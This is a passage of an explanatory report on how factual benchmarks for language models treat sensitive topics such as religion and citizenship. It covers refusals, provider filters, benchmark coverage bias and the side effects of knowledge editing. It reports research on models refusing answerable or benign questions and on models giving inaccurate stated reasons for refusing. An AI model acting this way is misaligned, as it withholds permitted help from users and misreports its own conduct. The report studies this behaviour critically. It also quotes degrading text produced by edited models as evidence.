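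*KGHaluBench* treats a refusal as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The argument for excluding sensitive topics is based on the opposite assumption, that the model could answer but declines to. Models refuse for both reasons. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often when a correct answer was harder to produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often on lottery results, less often on basketball and least often on financial markets. Few people would call lottery numbers a sensitive topic, so these refusals probably reflect missing knowledge.

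The same study found that no model refused when asked to check a fact instead of supplying it. A builder could try this with a sensitive relation, for example by asking whether Muhammad Ali was a Muslim. But the study didn't cover sensitive facts, and models may be more cautious about them.

Benchmarks could also use a format like BEAR's, in which models can't refuse, but this format doesn't work with many commercial models and can't measure how often users would get an answer.

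### What models would have answered

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to find out what models would have answered if they hadn't refused. They compared 26 models with public opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Their 864 questions come from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, with 1.53 million human responses. They sorted the questions into three tiers by how strongly they expected safety training to affect the answers:

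- 47 benign questions, such as how important family is in the respondent's life;
- 788 moderate questions, which concern values but aren't direct targets of safety training;
- 29 sensitive questions, on matters such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

The models had to choose a number on the survey's scale. The score measures how close that number is to the average answer in the country concerned:

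score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest option − lowest option)

For example, Libyans gave an average of 1.1 when asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. A model that answers 1 scores 1 − 0.1/9, or about 0.99.

A refusal contains no number to score, but a model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it writes one. At the point where a refusal began, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities of the permitted numbers, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer they implied. Suppose a model about to refuse a four-option question gives the numbers 1 to 4 probabilities of 1%, 2%, 6% and 1%. Rescaled, these become 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, which implies an answer of 2.7. If the survey average is 2.9, the implied answer scores about 0.93.

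When models did answer, the most probable number matched their answer 92.5% of the time, so the method seems sound on average, but it is unreliable for single questions. In one model, reversing the order of the options changed the score of a hidden answer by 0.147 on average.

Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. On the sensitive questions, the hidden answers behind refusals scored 0.718 on average, and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this pattern the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has formed a reasonable answer but its training stops it from giving that answer. The difference of 0.028 is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, so the safer conclusion is that the hidden answers were at least as good as the open ones. A scorer who treated these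 refusals as ignorance would usually be wrong.

Other experiments also suggest that training can block an answer without erasing it. Over three training stages, the model OLMo 32B's refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% and then 35.7%, while the score of its answers went from 0.599 to 0.670 and then 0.667. The researchers also took questions that another model answered for one country but refused for another, and copied the model's internal states from the answered case into the refused one. This turned 42 of 48 refusals into answers, although the 48 cases came from only eight questions.

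Rewording the questions also reduced refusals. Models refused 24.1% of the sensitive questions when asked to imagine being a citizen of the country, but 17.6% when asked how an average citizen would respond. GPT-4o mini refused to say how much it trusted people of another religion when asked to imagine being Tunisian. When asked how the average Tunisian would respond, it answered 3, and the survey average was 2.9.

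### Withheld answers and wrong answers

Zahraei and colleagues used both refusal rates and scores to separate two problems that look the same if a test counts only correct answers. Of the 29 sensitive questions, they classed 11 as suppressed, because models often refused but were fairly accurate when they answered, and nine as biased, because models answered readily but their answers were far from the survey average. The other nine showed neither problem. Rewording may help with the suppressed questions, but the biased ones probably require different training data.

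The results by topic are averages over the instruction-trained models:

| Topic | Questions | Refusal rate | Score when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

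The paper presents LGBTQ+ questions as the typical case of suppressed knowledge and gender equality as the typical case of bias, although models scored 0.58 on both when they answered. The two topics therefore differ only in how often models refused. Religious tolerance falls in the middle on both measures, and two of its six questions are among the suppressed ones.

Refusal rates also varied by country. Models came closest to the survey averages for Palestine, but their refusal rate was highest there, at 35.2%. A test that ignored refusals would show only the close match, and one that removed the sensitive questions would show neither result.

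### Whether the choice of questions drives the result

Zahraei and colleagues hand-picked only 29 questions for the sensitive tier. To check whether their choice explained the result, they had three language models rate the sensitivity of all 864 questions without seeing which ones had led to refusals. The top quarter contained 222 questions, including all 29 hand-picked ones.

On this wider set, the difference between the average scores of hidden and open answers disappeared. Hidden answers still did better on a second measure, which compares the whole spread of answers with the spread in the survey, but their advantage was about half as large. The researchers conclude that the effect is limited to the narrow group of topics that safety training targets. They may be right, but the same result would be expected if the 29 questions happened to be unusually favourable to hidden answers. Testing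 more questions on the same topics, chosen by someone else, would help to settle which explanation is correct.

The refusal counts are uncertain too. A small language model classified the replies, and three people checked 500 that it had labelled as refusals. They found by majority vote that 136 of these (27%) contained an answer. Some included an estimate after a disclaimer about lacking survey data, and others included an illustrative number after a refusal to give an opinion. After correcting for such errors across all replies, the researchers still found more refusals on sensitive questions than on benign ones, but the gap for FANAR, an Arabic model, fell from 20.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

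The study shows that a refusal alone is poor evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. But it can't show how often a model could have correctly answered a question it refused about a person's faith, because none of the study's questions is about a fact concerning a named person, and judging how Tunisians feel about other religions is a different task from recalling Ali's religion.

### Blocks by the provider

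Some apparent refusals come from filters that are separate from the model. Companies that offer models over the internet often run these filters, which can stop a question before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. If a benchmark counts these blocks as wrong answers, its score partly measures the filter.

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) describes an extreme case. The test hides logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, and has nothing to do with religion or politics. Yet the provider's filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1, and one more attempt failed for technical reasons. On the remaining 14, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 for recovering the facts, where 1 is perfect. Over all 600 attempts it scored 0.023, the lowest of the 25 models.

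Eisner treats such results as lower bounds and reports filter blocks, connection failures and invalid answers in separate columns. This matters because the causes differ between models. GPT-6 Astra also missed 50 puzzles, but all because of connection failures. The wording of the input mattered too, as Claude Opus 5 returned nothing for any of the 120 puzzles in formal notation but did respond to many of the versions in ordinary prose.

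In other cases the cause is unclear. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating every request for 100 user profiles. After up to five retries of each failed request, only 95 of the 37,500 requests ended in an error. About 70% of these errors concerned the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, all from two models by the French company Mistral. Mistral Medium 3.1 failed on 48 of its 100 requests about the conflict, but on only four about the other 14 topics combined. The pattern suggests a filter or deliberate training, but the researchers say confirming this would require further study.

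The overall error rate of 0.25% hides this concentration, which is a good reason to report failures by topic and model. The failures also affected the benchmark's main result, which measures how similar a model's facts are for different users. Mistral Medium's score on the conflict was the lowest of any model on any topic, partly because several replies were empty or invalid. The researchers separately mention that Claude 3.5 itself refused in words 58 times, mainly when the user profile described a child.

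Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that are censored in China. The provider's interface blocked four requests with an error message and returned nothing for another eight. In 72 more cases, the model's written reasoning dealt with the topic, but its final answer contained none of the topic's key words. Counting only error messages would have missed 80 of these 84 non-answers. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so researchers could also run the same questions on their own computers to help separate the effects of the provider's filter from those of the model's training.

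### Refusals that come and go

If a benchmark builder excludes the topics that models refuse today, the list may soon be out of date. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, track such changes with a system called AI Watchman. About every two weeks, it asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

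Religion in society, ethics and politics was among the three categories that GPT-5 refused most. Dai and colleagues also combined the GPT models' refusals with flags from OpenAI's separate moderation filter to approximate what a ChatGPT user would see. Religious traditions, led by Islam, were among the top three categories in this combined result. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of the filter's flags, so accounts of wars or persecution may explain the ranking better than religion itself.

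Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise involved at most four of them. GPT-4.1 had not previously refused the page on anti-abortion movements, but it refused 75 times when the researchers repeated that request 100 times. A benchmark builder who tried each question only once could therefore keep or drop it largely by chance.

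The stated reasons for refusing also need checking. Text length was the stated reason in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, although the model had repeated many longer pages. Repeating a page is a different task from answering a short question, so these refusal rates don't predict how often a model would refuse to name someone's religion.

### Current models

There is little direct evidence on whether models from 2026 refuse factual questions about religion or nationality. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) comes fairly close but covers political topics. It gave models a short biography of the user with each question. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of these prompts on the first attempt and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%, while some other models refused fewer than 1%. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time when the biography suggested a conservative and 3.1% in the comparison group, so a refusal rate measured without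 user information may not apply to all users.

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, suggests that religion may not be the main trigger for refusals. The study asked five small models to attribute values in settings that included churches, mosques and temples. One model, InternVL3-8B, refused 65.1% of the prompts about political values but fewer than 1% of those about moral or ethical values. Its refusal rate on the political prompts varied by setting, from 52% for Hindu temples to 72% for Christian churches. Three of the other models almost never refused. Excluding religion because of InternVL3-8B's refusals would remove many questions that it answers.

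Models seem unlikely to refuse generally to state the religion or citizenship of well-known people. In Staufer and Morehouse's study, larger commercial models often gave public figures' religion correctly, although they were asked to complete a sentence, which may provoke fewer refusals than a direct question. Models are more likely to refuse when asked about private people, and refusing may be the right response. Counting those refusals as errors would penalise a model for protecting someone's privacy, while dropping the questions would hide the refusals.

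### Counting refusals instead of removing questions

Several benchmarks already report refusals in enough detail to make exclusion unnecessary. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models answer from documents they are given, sorts every reply into one of six categories that distinguish wrong answers, refusals of answerable questions, and correct refusals. A benchmark on religion could do the same, counting a refusal as correct only if the question is about a private person or has no known answer. It would also need a category for replies that leave religion out without refusing, which *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) investigates.

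Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) show in *GYROval* how to leave refusals out of a score without hiding them. Their benchmark asks 20 models to choose between two reasonable courses of action, one of which may reflect more religious values and the other more secular ones. They exclude unusable replies from the main score and report how many there were in each test condition. To let readers see whether the missing replies affect the conclusions, they also repeat the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that question. In the English version, 2,658 of 148,500 replies were unusable, but only 51 of these were explicit refusals. Most of the others were blank or unreadable, so it would have been wrong to attribute most of the unusable replies to caution.

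## What a score says about topics left out

Didenko and colleagues could fill the gaps in GYROval because only a small share of the replies was missing. When a builder removes a whole topic, no replies on that topic are left to estimate from. It is still possible to calculate, with simple arithmetic, the most that the topic could have changed the score.

### How far a missing topic can move a score

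Suppose a benchmark has ten relations that count equally. The builder drops two of them, religion and citizenship, and a model averages 90% on the other eight. Its score on all ten would have been:

full score = (1 − d) × k + d × x

Here d is the share of the benchmark that the builder dropped, k is the score on the rest, and x is the unknown score on the dropped part. With d = 0.2 and k = 0.90, the full score is 0.72 + 0.2x. It would be 72% if the model got every dropped question wrong and 92% if it got every one right. This range is always as wide as d.

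If religion were dropped from a benchmark as large as KAMEL, a model's possible scores on the full benchmark would span only 0.43 percentage points, but its accuracy on the religion questions could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

An exclusion can also reverse the order of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight kept relations | 90% | 87% |
| Two dropped relations | 50% | 80% |
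| All ten | 82% | 85.6% |

A leads by 3 points on the published score but trails by 3.6 on the full one. B overtakes A when B's lead on the dropped relations exceeds (1 − d)/d times A's lead on the kept ones. Here the threshold is 4 × 3 = 12 points, and B leads by 30. To be certain of staying ahead whatever the scores on the dropped relations, A would need a lead of more than 25 points on the kept ones, which is rare among models that anyone would seriously compare.

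### Why the remaining topics are a poor guide

Benchmark builders usually drop a topic because they expect models to behave differently on it. Compared with the topics that were kept, a model would probably score lower on a topic dropped because models refuse to answer, and higher on one dropped because the answers are easy to guess from names. A reader who sees a published score of 90% will probably assume that the model would have scored about the same on the missing topics. Without knowing why those topics were dropped, the reader can't tell whether that estimate is too high or too low.

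Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. A class's average test score has this problem if the students who expected to fail skipped the test.

KAMEL shows how large the error can be. The best model Kalo and Fichtel tested scored 31% on religion and 46% on citizenship, but averaged about 17% on the other 232 relations.

The inference would be safer if the builder had picked the dropped relations at random, for instance to save computing time. Even then, two relations out of ten could be unusual by chance. The inference would also be reasonable if researchers had already scored many similar models on both the kept and the dropped relations and found a consistent gap. But a developer's next round of safety training could change that gap, so researchers would have to keep checking it.

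### Rankings on culturally sensitive questions

A few studies have scored both parts. The best known is *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), which examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often translate to test models in other languages. The study's 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and marked those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. A question counted as "culturally sensitive" if at least half of its annotators gave it the same mark. The term does not refer to privacy or harm in this study.

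By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were sensitive and 2,058 were neutral. Every sampled question in the subject World Religions was sensitive, so a builder who kept only the neutral questions would lose that subject. The neutral set also lacks Moral Scenarios, which asks about moral standards in the United States, leaving 55 of the 57 subjects.

Singh and colleagues then tested 14 models in 42 languages and compared their ranks on each set with their ranks on all 2,850 questions. On the neutral set, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, by a combined 3.7 places. On the sensitive set, 5.7 models changed rank, by a combined 7.3 places. In French, German and Spanish, Qwen2.5 7B fell three places on the sensitive questions. The Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise. Both are made by Cohere, where the study's first author and several co-authors worked.

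The contrast between the two sets is partly due to their sizes. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so the ranking on them was bound to be similar to the full ranking, and a small set of questions changes ranks more than a large one even if culture has no effect. The smaller figures are more relevant to someone deciding whether to drop the sensitive questions, because they show the effect of dropping them, which is that three or four of the 14 models move by about one place each. The larger figures matter to someone who wants to know which model is best on the sensitive questions.

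Most models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones. The large open models averaged 66.8% and 61.6% respectively, so dropping the sensitive questions would have lowered their overall average by about 1.4 points. The mix of subjects explains much of this difference. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the neutral ones, while science and mathematics make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. In a smaller version of the benchmark, with 200 questions of each kind, models did worse on the sensitive ones.

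The results also provide little information about most of the world's cultures. Of the questions that annotators linked to a single culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States.

Later studies give examples of differences between models that a benchmark without sensitive questions would not show. *The Art of Asking* (2025) used the same split to compare a model trained on plain translations of prompts with one trained on translations reworded to sound natural. They scored about the same on neutral questions (67.7% and 67.6%), but on sensitive ones the second scored 63.5% and the first 60.5%. A developer who had tested only neutral questions would have concluded that the rewording made no difference. However, each set had 200 questions, so the three-point difference is only about six questions.

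*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 language groups. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 55.6 to 52.8 overall and led in four of the five cultural areas. Claude led by 58.2 to 55.7 in the fifth, "Beliefs, Values, and Knowledge Systems". If the benchmark had left out that area, readers could not have inferred Claude's lead there from the other four.

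This lead could be due to chance too, since the area has only 189 questions. The scoring may also have contributed, because it penalises a wrong answer more than a non-committal one. Claude gave non-committal answers to 17.8% of all questions and GPT-5.5 to 1.7%, so Claude's lead on beliefs may partly reflect which questions it answered that way.

### Topics that drop out without a decision

A topic can drop out of a benchmark even if nobody considers it sensitive. LAMA's single-token rule would exclude most country names for RoBERTa. Wiland and colleagues found that, for RoBERTa's base version, the rule also removes an average of 63% of the questions in each LAMA relation, including all of the questions about which instrument a musician plays.

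The losses grow when researchers compare several models. To give every model the same questions, they keep only the answers that are a single token for all of the models, so adding one model to the comparison can remove a country from the test for all of them. The rule also favours countries that English-language writers mention often, because words that appear often in the text used to build a model's vocabulary are more likely to get a token of their own.

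Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, measured how far LAMA and a similar multilingual test, X-FACTR, lean towards the West. Both draw on T-REx, a collection of Wikidata triples matched to summaries of English Wikipedia articles. Across 26 relations about people or places, the share of triples concerning 21 Western countries was 57.1% in T-REx, 63.6% in LAMA and 62.7% in X-FACTR.

Keleg and Magdy attribute the skew to the match with English Wikipedia. The one-token rule is unlikely to be the main reason LAMA's share is higher than that of T-REx, because X-FACTR allows longer answers and has almost the same share as LAMA.

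Religion is an exception to the Western pattern. Islam is the answer to 53.7% of the English religion questions in mLAMA, the multilingual version of LAMA. Reporting bias may be part of the reason. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022), a survey of bias in databases like Wikidata, describes this as people's tendency to write down what they find unusual. Writers of English Wikipedia may be more likely to mention that a ruler is Muslim than that a ruler is Christian.

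A topic can also stay in a benchmark but have a meaningless score. A multilingual version of BERT got 54.6% of the religion questions right in Russian and 1.5% in English. The English template was "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion", which calls for an adjective such as "Islamic", while almost all the accepted answers were nouns such as "Islam". Someone who saw only the English score might have concluded that the model knew nothing about religion and dropped those questions.

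To reduce the skew, Keleg and Magdy built a benchmark of 78,259 triples that pairs Western facts with facts from Arab, Asian or South American countries. For each relation, they drew up to 1,000 triples from each side of a pair. Arabic and Korean models tended to do better on facts from culturally closer countries, so the choice of countries can affect which model looks more knowledgeable. The researchers used country of citizenship (P27) to assign people to a side. A builder who removes P27 from the questions should therefore still keep the citizenship data, because without it nobody can easily check which countries the remaining questions cover.

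Translation rules can spread an exclusion from one language to others. In *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated 12 English benchmarks, for a total of 61 languages including English, and had GPT-4o flag questions that no longer suited the culture of the new language. To keep the languages comparable, they removed each flagged question from all 61, so a question flagged in Arabic would also disappear from the Thai and English versions.

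GPT-4o flagged 1.1% of the translated items, but the final benchmark has 9.5% fewer items than Han and colleagues started with. Poor translations account for some of the loss. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, lost the most, at 28% of its items, though GPT-4o flagged 6.3% of them.

### Which religions and countries remain

A benchmark that includes religion may still cover it unevenly. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) used Wikidata to look up the religion of people and other entities named in 20 benchmarks. Fifteen benchmarks had more than 30 entries with a religion listed, and in 14 of those, Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common.

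Christianity's place among the top three is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because it has more followers than any other religion and would also rank there in a benchmark that represented the world's population perfectly. The figures for places are stronger evidence. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, the United States accounts for 56% of the named locations and the United Kingdom for 9%. Kraft and colleagues also read the papers that introduced 30 popular benchmarks and found that none gave better representation of social groups as a reason for building the benchmark.

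Their method counts the religions of people who appear in questions on any subject, while the mLAMA figure is a count of answers to questions about religion. That may be why one points to Christianity and the other to Islam. A builder who reports coverage of religion should give both counts.

A count of countries can also mislead. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, examined all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers that OpenAI released in 2024. They found that 362 questions (8.4%) concern the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But 128 of these are about Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality there was founded. They traced these 117 to a single contributor. Without Colombia, the share falls to 5.4%.

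These founding dates make up 2.7% of the benchmark, so a model that had memorised them could gain up to 2.7 points, enough to change the order of two models with close scores. Religion isn't one of SimpleQA's ten topic labels, which include politics, sports and video games. Any questions about religion are under other labels, so a breakdown by topic gives no score for it. OpenAI also required every question to have a single, indisputable answer, which excludes many religious and territorial disputes without needing to list them.

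Zahra and colleagues also scored each question from 0 to 2 on each of six cultural faults. This part of the audit is much less reliable than the counts. They gave every question one point for depending on English-language sources, so that score can't distinguish between questions. They also define one point as meaning that alternatives to English sources exist, yet conclude that every question requires English sources.

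The fixed point also accounts for most of the gap between SimpleQA and 50 questions they wrote themselves, many of them about oral traditions and community knowledge. SimpleQA averaged 1.78 points and their own questions averaged 0.64. The point for English sources, which they gave to none of their own questions, accounts for 1.00 of the 1.14-point difference.

Other scores don't fit the definitions. SimpleQA requires every question to have one indisputable answer, but the automated scoring marked this as a fault in only 24% of them. Questions that left out the Global South were supposed to get two points. More than 90% of the questions don't mention it, but none got two points. When two people scored a sample of 52 questions, their agreement on this fault was −0.40 even after they had discussed their differences, which is worse than the 0 expected by chance.

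The scores are therefore weak evidence that questions about the Global South have more cultural faults than others. The counts by country don't depend on these scores, and *SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected version of the benchmark, had already noted the Colombian questions.

Some of the gaps come from Wikidata itself. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed about 6.5 million entries on people as they stood in August 2026. Only 38% included a citizenship statement. Western Europe and North America accounted for about 53% of these statements, nearly four times their 14% share of the world's population. (The study elsewhere gives a ratio of 5.5, which doesn't match these shares.) Norway alone accounted for 3.4% of the statements.

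A benchmark about citizenship can't include the other 62% of people, however carefully its builder samples. Keleg and Magdy's method for balancing their benchmark can't include them either, because it selects people by citizenship.

Entries that record a citizenship list about two on average. Some people have more than one because they are dual nationals, like Natalie Portman, and others probably because they lived in a state that later changed its name or borders. A builder who deletes every question with more than one answer would therefore lose many more people than just the dual nationals.

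Kronk didn't measure religion, but its results for two other sensitive traits suggest that editors record such traits selectively. Only 1.2% of the entries listed an ethnicity and 0.2% a sexual orientation. About three-quarters of the people with a listed orientation were not heterosexual. Statistical tests suggested that whether citizenship is missing depends largely on other recorded facts, such as how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article about the person. Whether ethnicity or sexual orientation is missing seemed to depend on the trait itself, though Kronk notes that the tests can't prove this. If so, a random sample of entries that list either trait would mostly contain people whose ethnicity or orientation an editor thought worth recording, and a model's score on them would be a poor guide to its answers about anyone else.

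## What tests on named people have found

Researchers who kept sensitive relations in their tests have found effects that would not have appeared with less sensitive facts. The most detailed example comes from knowledge editing, which changes one fact stored in a trained model. Other examples come from asking about obscure people and from asking the same question in several languages.

### How knowledge editing works

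Editing methods can update a fact in a language model, such as a footballer's new citizenship, without retraining the whole model. They adjust a small part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers could also use these methods to correct or delete facts at a person's request, and Staufer lists local edits among the methods for making a model unlearn personal data.

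Three methods matter here:

- Constrained fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new fact, with a limit on how far the weights may move.
- MEND uses a second, smaller network, which researchers train beforehand to turn an ordinary training step into a more targeted change.
- MEMIT calculates the change directly for several layers in the middle of the model and can insert many facts at once.

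MEMIT treats a layer as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads a name, the layer receives a list of numbers k that represents the person and multiplies it by a grid of weights W. The result carries what the model has stored about that person. To insert a new fact, MEMIT looks for a change Δ to the grid that meets two conditions:

(W + Δ) × k ≈ v, for the person whose fact is changing

(W + Δ) × k′ ≈ W × k′, for everyone and everything else

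Here v is the list of numbers that makes the model give the new answer. The second condition holds only roughly, because the model uses the same grid for every person. Changing the answer for one person may also change the answers for people whose names have similar representations.

Researchers usually check whether the edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when they reword the question, and whether unrelated facts have stayed the same. They call the last check specificity and report it as an average. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) object that this average treats all unintended changes alike, even though some do more harm than others.

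### Edits to citizenship and four other properties

To look for the harmful changes, Halevy and colleagues built SeeSaw-CF, a dataset of 3,516 cases. Each case changes one property of a real person: citizenship, gender, place of birth, native language or field of work. None changes a person's religion. They started from CounterFact, the editing dataset that also supplied most of Hernandez and colleagues' factual relations. Most of the people in it are white men.

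In one case, researchers edit a model to change the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. They then ask the edited model about the native language of other people, such as Barack Obama, and about other properties of Stieltjes, such as his field of work. They also let the model freely continue a sentence about him for up to 100 tokens.

They applied all three editing methods to GPT-J, a model from 2021, and only MEMIT to four models from 2023: Llama 2, Mistral, and a version of each that its developer had trained to follow instructions.

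### What happened to other people

For the test on other people, Halevy and colleagues chose people for whom the new answer was already true. Obama's native language is English, so a change to Stieltjes should not affect it. The measure compares two probabilities before and after the edit:

D = probability of the correct answer − probability of the edited person's old answer

change in confidence = D after the edit − D before the edit

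Suppose the model initially gives, for Obama, a probability of 0.60 to "English" and 0.05 to "Dutch", so D is 0.55. If the edit changes these to 0.50 and 0.15, D falls to 0.35, a change of −0.20. A negative change means the model has become less confident in the right answer.

The paper makes this convention hard to follow because it describes comparing negative log probabilities, for which a higher number would mean a less likely answer. But the table captions and the statement that the change should ideally never be negative support the reading above.

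One table also has signs that conflict with the others. For MEMIT edits to citizenship in GPT-J, one breakdown by region gives changes of +0.09 for people from East Asia and +0.11 for people from Africa, while another gives −0.09 and −0.11 for the same experiment. All the GPT-J figures for gender and birthplace are reversed in the same way. The positive signs are probably right, because they agree with the breakdown by race and with the paper's count of cases in which confidence fell.

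On that reading, the result depends heavily on the method. With MEND, citizenship edits made GPT-J less confident about the citizenship of people from East Asia (−0.28) and Africa (−0.20), and barely changed its confidence for people from North America (−0.02). With MEMIT, confidence rose for the first two groups. The paper concludes that gender edits made models less confident about the gender of Asian, Black and Latine people, but in its figures for GPT-J, confidence rose for every racial group with every method.

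An edit that leaks to everyone can also raise the measure and look like an improvement, because the test people already have the new answer. If the model starts answering "English" for everyone, it becomes more confident in that answer for Obama. MEND's gender edits raised the measure by about 0.9 in every racial group, which probably means that the edited model assigned the new gender to almost anyone. Testing people who share the old answer would have revealed such leaks as a fall. Halevy and colleagues didn't test such people because a real change to the old fact might logically apply to some of them too.

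In the four models from 2023, most of the changes were smaller than 0.01. The paper counts more drops in confidence for the instruction-trained Mistral (22) than for GPT-J (9), but it counts a drop of 0.001 the same as one of 0.1. This test is therefore weak evidence that editing harms some groups more than others, except perhaps for MEND.

### What happened to other facts about the same person

The test on other properties is easier to interpret. The model ranks a fixed list of answers, such as 219 fields of work or 90 citizenships, and gets the point if it ranks the correct one first. The edit was to a different property, so none of these answers should change. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy before and after the edit.

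| Property edited | Property checked | Before | Fine-tuning | MEND | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Field of work | 18% | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Birthplace | Field of work | 22% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Gender | Field of work | 24% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| Field of work | Citizenship | 28% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Citizenship | Gender | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |

After a citizenship edit with MEND, GPT-J correctly gave the field of work for fewer than half as many people as before. Fine-tuning caused no such drop, but it may not have edited the model much. In a spot check, Halevy and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model's text often didn't reflect the edit.

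GPT-J's accuracy on these people's field of work was already low before editing, so it could not fall much. Most of the stronger models had larger drops. After citizenship edits with MEMIT, accuracy on field of work fell by 31 percentage points in Llama 2, 34 in Mistral and 22 in the instruction-trained Mistral, but rose by 4 points in the chat version of Llama 2.

Accuracy on birthplace also fell by 21 to 23 points in the three models with large losses. This drop is easier to defend than a drop in accuracy on occupation, because Japanese citizenship would be some reason to doubt that a French mathematician was born in France, but not that he was a mathematician.

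Halevy and colleagues take these results as evidence of strong gender and nationality biases, and they may be right. If a model associates certain countries with certain occupations, changing a person's country would change the occupation it predicts for them. But the edit may instead have damaged whatever the model had stored about that person. SeeSaw-CF doesn't include a control that would help separate the two explanations, such as changing a more neutral fact, like the name of someone's school, and then asking about their work.

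Either way, a developer would have missed the losses by testing edits only on facts about other people, or by checking only gender, which the models nearly always got right.

### What edited models wrote about people

For the third test, Halevy and colleagues collected 59,520 pairs of texts, one from before each edit and one from after. Three US-based raters read 252 of these pairs, all from GPT-J with MEMIT, and looked for seven flaws. They rated each flaw −1 if it was more present before the edit, 0 if there was no difference and +1 if it was more present after. The table gives average ratings for five of the flaws, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

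| Property edited | Pairs | Xenophobia | Injected religion | Racism | Classism | Sexism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 91 | +0.172* | +0.081* | +0.059* | +0.051* | +0.004 |
| Gender | 74 | −0.009 | −0.005 | −0.014 | +0.005 | +0.509* |
| Field of work | 87 | −0.008 | +0.023 | +0.004 | −0.004 | +0.027 |

The average of +0.172 for xenophobia means that, among 273 ratings (three raters for each of 91 pairs), "more after the edit" outnumbered "more before" by 47. It doesn't mean that 17.2% of the texts were xenophobic. The surplus was 22 ratings for injected religion, 16 for racism and 14 for classism.

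"Injected religion" covered invented religious details, stray remarks about rituals and the assumption that a person follows the faith most stereotypically associated with their background. Changing a person's citizenship could therefore lead the model to add a religion that nobody had mentioned.

Some texts were much worse than the averages suggest. After the researchers edited GPT-J to change the mathematician Michel Chasles's citizenship from French to stateless, it described him as "a legal concept that emerged in the wake of the Holocaust". The raters noticed that texts produced after edits to statelessness often mentioned the persecution of Jews. After an edit from male to female, a text described the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat". Halevy and colleagues point out that models would need this kind of edit for transgender women, and might then describe them in dehumanising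 terms.

Edits to a person's field of work produced no significant change in any of the seven flaws. If Halevy and colleagues had kept only that property, because it is less sensitive than citizenship or gender, the human ratings would have given no sign that an edit can make a model's descriptions more xenophobic or sexist.

### How far these ratings can be trusted

The raters knew what each edit had changed and which text the model wrote after it, so their expectations could have influenced their ratings. Some of the definitions made this more likely. For example, the guidelines listed as racism the assumption that an Asian person can't have been born in Europe or the United States. A text that gave a newly "Japanese" physicist a birthplace in Japan could count as racist under that rule, even if the model was only following the edit.

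The edits also went mostly in one direction. Each new citizenship had to come from outside the person's own continent, but 77 of the 90 options were European, a count that must include states that no longer exist. Europeans could therefore receive only one of the other 13: six Asian citizenships, two each from Africa, North America and Oceania, and one with no continent, presumably statelessness. Most of the rated edits turned Europeans into citizens of Asian, Middle Eastern or African countries, so they can't show whether the reverse, such as turning a Nigerian into a Swede, would have a similar effect.

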